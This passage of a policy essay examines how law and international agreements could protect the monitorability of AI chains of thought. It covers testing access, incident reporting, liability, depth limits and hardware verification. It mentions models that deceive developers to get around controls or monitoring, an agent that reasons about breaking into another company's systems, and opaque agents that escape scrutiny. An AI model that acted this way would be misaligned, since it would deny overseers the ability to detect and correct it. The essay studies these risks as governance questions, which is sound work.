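Britain set up AISI in 2023 without giving it legal power over developers. It sees models before release because companies agree to show them, and it can publish what it finds but can't block a release. This arrangement has produced some of the best public evidence on monitorability, including the tests of Astra's silent reasoning. But AISI could only warn that some of its test problems might have been in Astra's training data. An inspector with full access to that data could have checked. Testing a model before release also provides little evidence about how it will behave if its developer later runs it with more loops.

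A company that dislikes AISI's findings could offer it less access next time. A legal right of access would remove that threat, though it might weaken the informal cooperation that lets testers and developers discuss problems early.

The published commitments under the White House accord of September 2026 do not mention the chain of thought. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House released with leading AI companies, as a voluntary step towards self-regulation.

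California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, does not mention chains of thought or monitorability either. It comes closest in its rules on serious incidents, which require developers to tell the state when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Because developers can report only the deception they notice, a lab with poor monitoring may have less to report than a careful one and look safer.

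State laws also do not specify what investigation must follow a reported incident or what evidence the developer must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, so requiring developers to preserve those records would be an easy improvement. The European code asks developers to analyze the root cause of an incident, including the model outputs that led to it, and to keep the documentation for at least five years.

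### Who answers when the reasoning is missing

Cullen O'Keefe and Winter argue in the legal publication Lawfare (November 2026) that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. Law often depends on why someone acted. Criminal liability generally requires a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act, according to an explainer in Just Security. Contract disputes can also depend on motive. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman imagines two companies whose AI agents agreed to an ambiguous contract. One company's lawyer might want to examine the "state of mind" of the other company's agent, because good-faith performance depends partly on a party's honesty.

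However, O'Keefe (2025) notes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break it. For now, courts have to ask what the people behind the agent intended, knew or neglected. A chain of thought can help answer that. If an agent wrote for days about breaking into another company's systems, and the developer's monitor flagged it, the developer can hardly claim it had no warning.

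*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives reasons to think the law can manage without such a record. It argues that courts infer intent from conduct or attribute one person's intent to another, so intent in law has never been a simple report of someone's thoughts. Existing rules also make employers and companies answer for those who act on their behalf. A delivery company, for example, is liable for its driver's carelessness without anyone having to establish what the driver was thinking. A court could treat an AI agent's conduct in much the same way.

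This is a good way to decide who should pay, but it helps less in finding out what went wrong. When liability depends on the developer's own carelessness, the victim needs evidence that the developer missed or ignored a warning. On prevention, Kolt (2026) similarly warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

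Opacity could even reduce what a lab expects to pay. In the earlier example, a lab chose an opaque model because it bore only a fifth of the damage of 4. Missing evidence could have the same effect if victims could prove carelessness in only a fifth of cases. If the law instead presumed carelessness whenever a lab used an unmonitorable agent, a lab that could rebut the presumption in a fifth of cases would expect to pay 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, far more than the 1 it gains from opacity. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) both find that current law leaves gaps in developers' liability.

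O'Keefe and Winter state a stronger principle, that capabilities must not advance at the expense of scrutability. This would be very hard to apply as a literal legal rule. Better pretraining probably increases silent reasoning, so the rule might forbid ordinary progress as well as latent reasoning. It would also forbid the small losses of monitorability that Korbak and colleagues thought reasonable in exchange for much better alignment. Requiring a minimum level of monitorability for agents with access to important systems would keep most of the benefit and be easier to enforce.

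A presumption of carelessness would be more flexible, since a lab could still use an opaque model if it accepted the liability. But no lab could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe, so liability alone can't deter the worst risks. Liability could also discourage labs from keeping readable records if those records mainly helped victims sue, unless the law required them or treated their absence as evidence against the lab.

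*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws. Readable reasoning would help a regulator check whether developers had done this. An agent that refuses an illegal order in a test may do so because it respects the law or only because it suspects it is being tested, and its chain of thought might show which.

### A rule that stops at the border

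A government can apply a rule to every model sold in its territory, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. But a foreign lab could still use an opaque model internally for research, so a sales rule would not prevent the most dangerous internal uses. A rule on development would cover those uses only within the government's own territory, and might push labs to move.

How much a country risks by acting alone depends on the efficiency it gives up. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a k-fold gain in efficiency is worth

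12 × ln k / ln 5

months of growth. The 30% gain that one estimate gives for looping comes to about 2 months, a threefold gain to about 8, and a tenfold gain to about 17. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A leading country could therefore probably give up loops and keep its lead over open models. Giving up a tenfold gain could cost it the whole lead if open-weight developers took the gain for themselves. The comparison is rough, because compute is only one source of progress and the lag differs from one ability to another.

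Open weights also make enforcement harder. Once a developer has published a model, no government can recall every copy, and users can retrain it or remove its safeguards. A regulator could still stop cloud companies from offering an opaque model and keep it out of hospitals, banks and government. Open models are easier to regulate in one respect, because anyone can read their design and calculate their opaque serial depth.

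### Checking compliance without seeing the design

Two rival countries would each want proof that the other was obeying a limit, but neither would want to hand over its best models. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that if countries made a serious effort, they could within a few years verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres. One scheme would need verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides trust, where they could run computations without revealing the contents.

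For a limit on depth, the check might work like this:

1. The hardware in a lab's data centre records a digital fingerprint of the model and the software running it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the design, but changes if the lab alters either.
2. The lab submits the same model and software to the shared data centre, which confirms that the fingerprints match.
3. A program that both countries have inspected calculates the model's opaque serial depth and reports only whether it is within the limit.
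4. The hardware keeps checking the fingerprint, so the lab can't quietly add loops later.

Inspectors could also rerun random samples of a data centre's recorded work. If 1% of the work broke the rule, a sample of 300 pieces would include at least one violation with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This would catch a lab that regularly ran an opaque model, but could easily miss one that did so rarely, and it would miss work in an undeclared data centre.

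A monitorability test would be harder to check in this way, because both countries would have to agree on the tasks and the monitor, and a developer that knew the tasks could train for them. But a depth limit doesn't cover most of the effects training has on a chain of thought. An agreement on a depth limit could therefore prevent a race into latent reasoning and leave ordinary declines in faithfulness to each country's own regulators.

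The Singapore Consensus gives such an agreement some scientific support. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The document lists honest, human-readable chains of thought among its research priorities for preventing a loss of control. It also describes hardware-based verification as an area of mutual interest, because countries could check each other's commitments without exposing sensitive intellectual property. But the contributors wrote as individuals and described the document as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document", so it doesn't commit any government or company to keeping reasoning readable.

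People inside the labs also support building such tools. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki and Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement doesn't address readable reasoning, but much of the same hardware could serve both purposes.

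Talks between the United States and China have produced less detail. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries would open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, Donald Trump spoke of joint guardrails after the two presidents met in November but didn't say what they were, and China called for AI to remain under human control in its account of the meeting. Human control could include readable reasoning, but the phrase sets no standard for it. The incident channel may be more useful at first. If one country's AI agents attacked systems in the other, their chains of thought could help show that the attack was an accident and that no government had ordered it.
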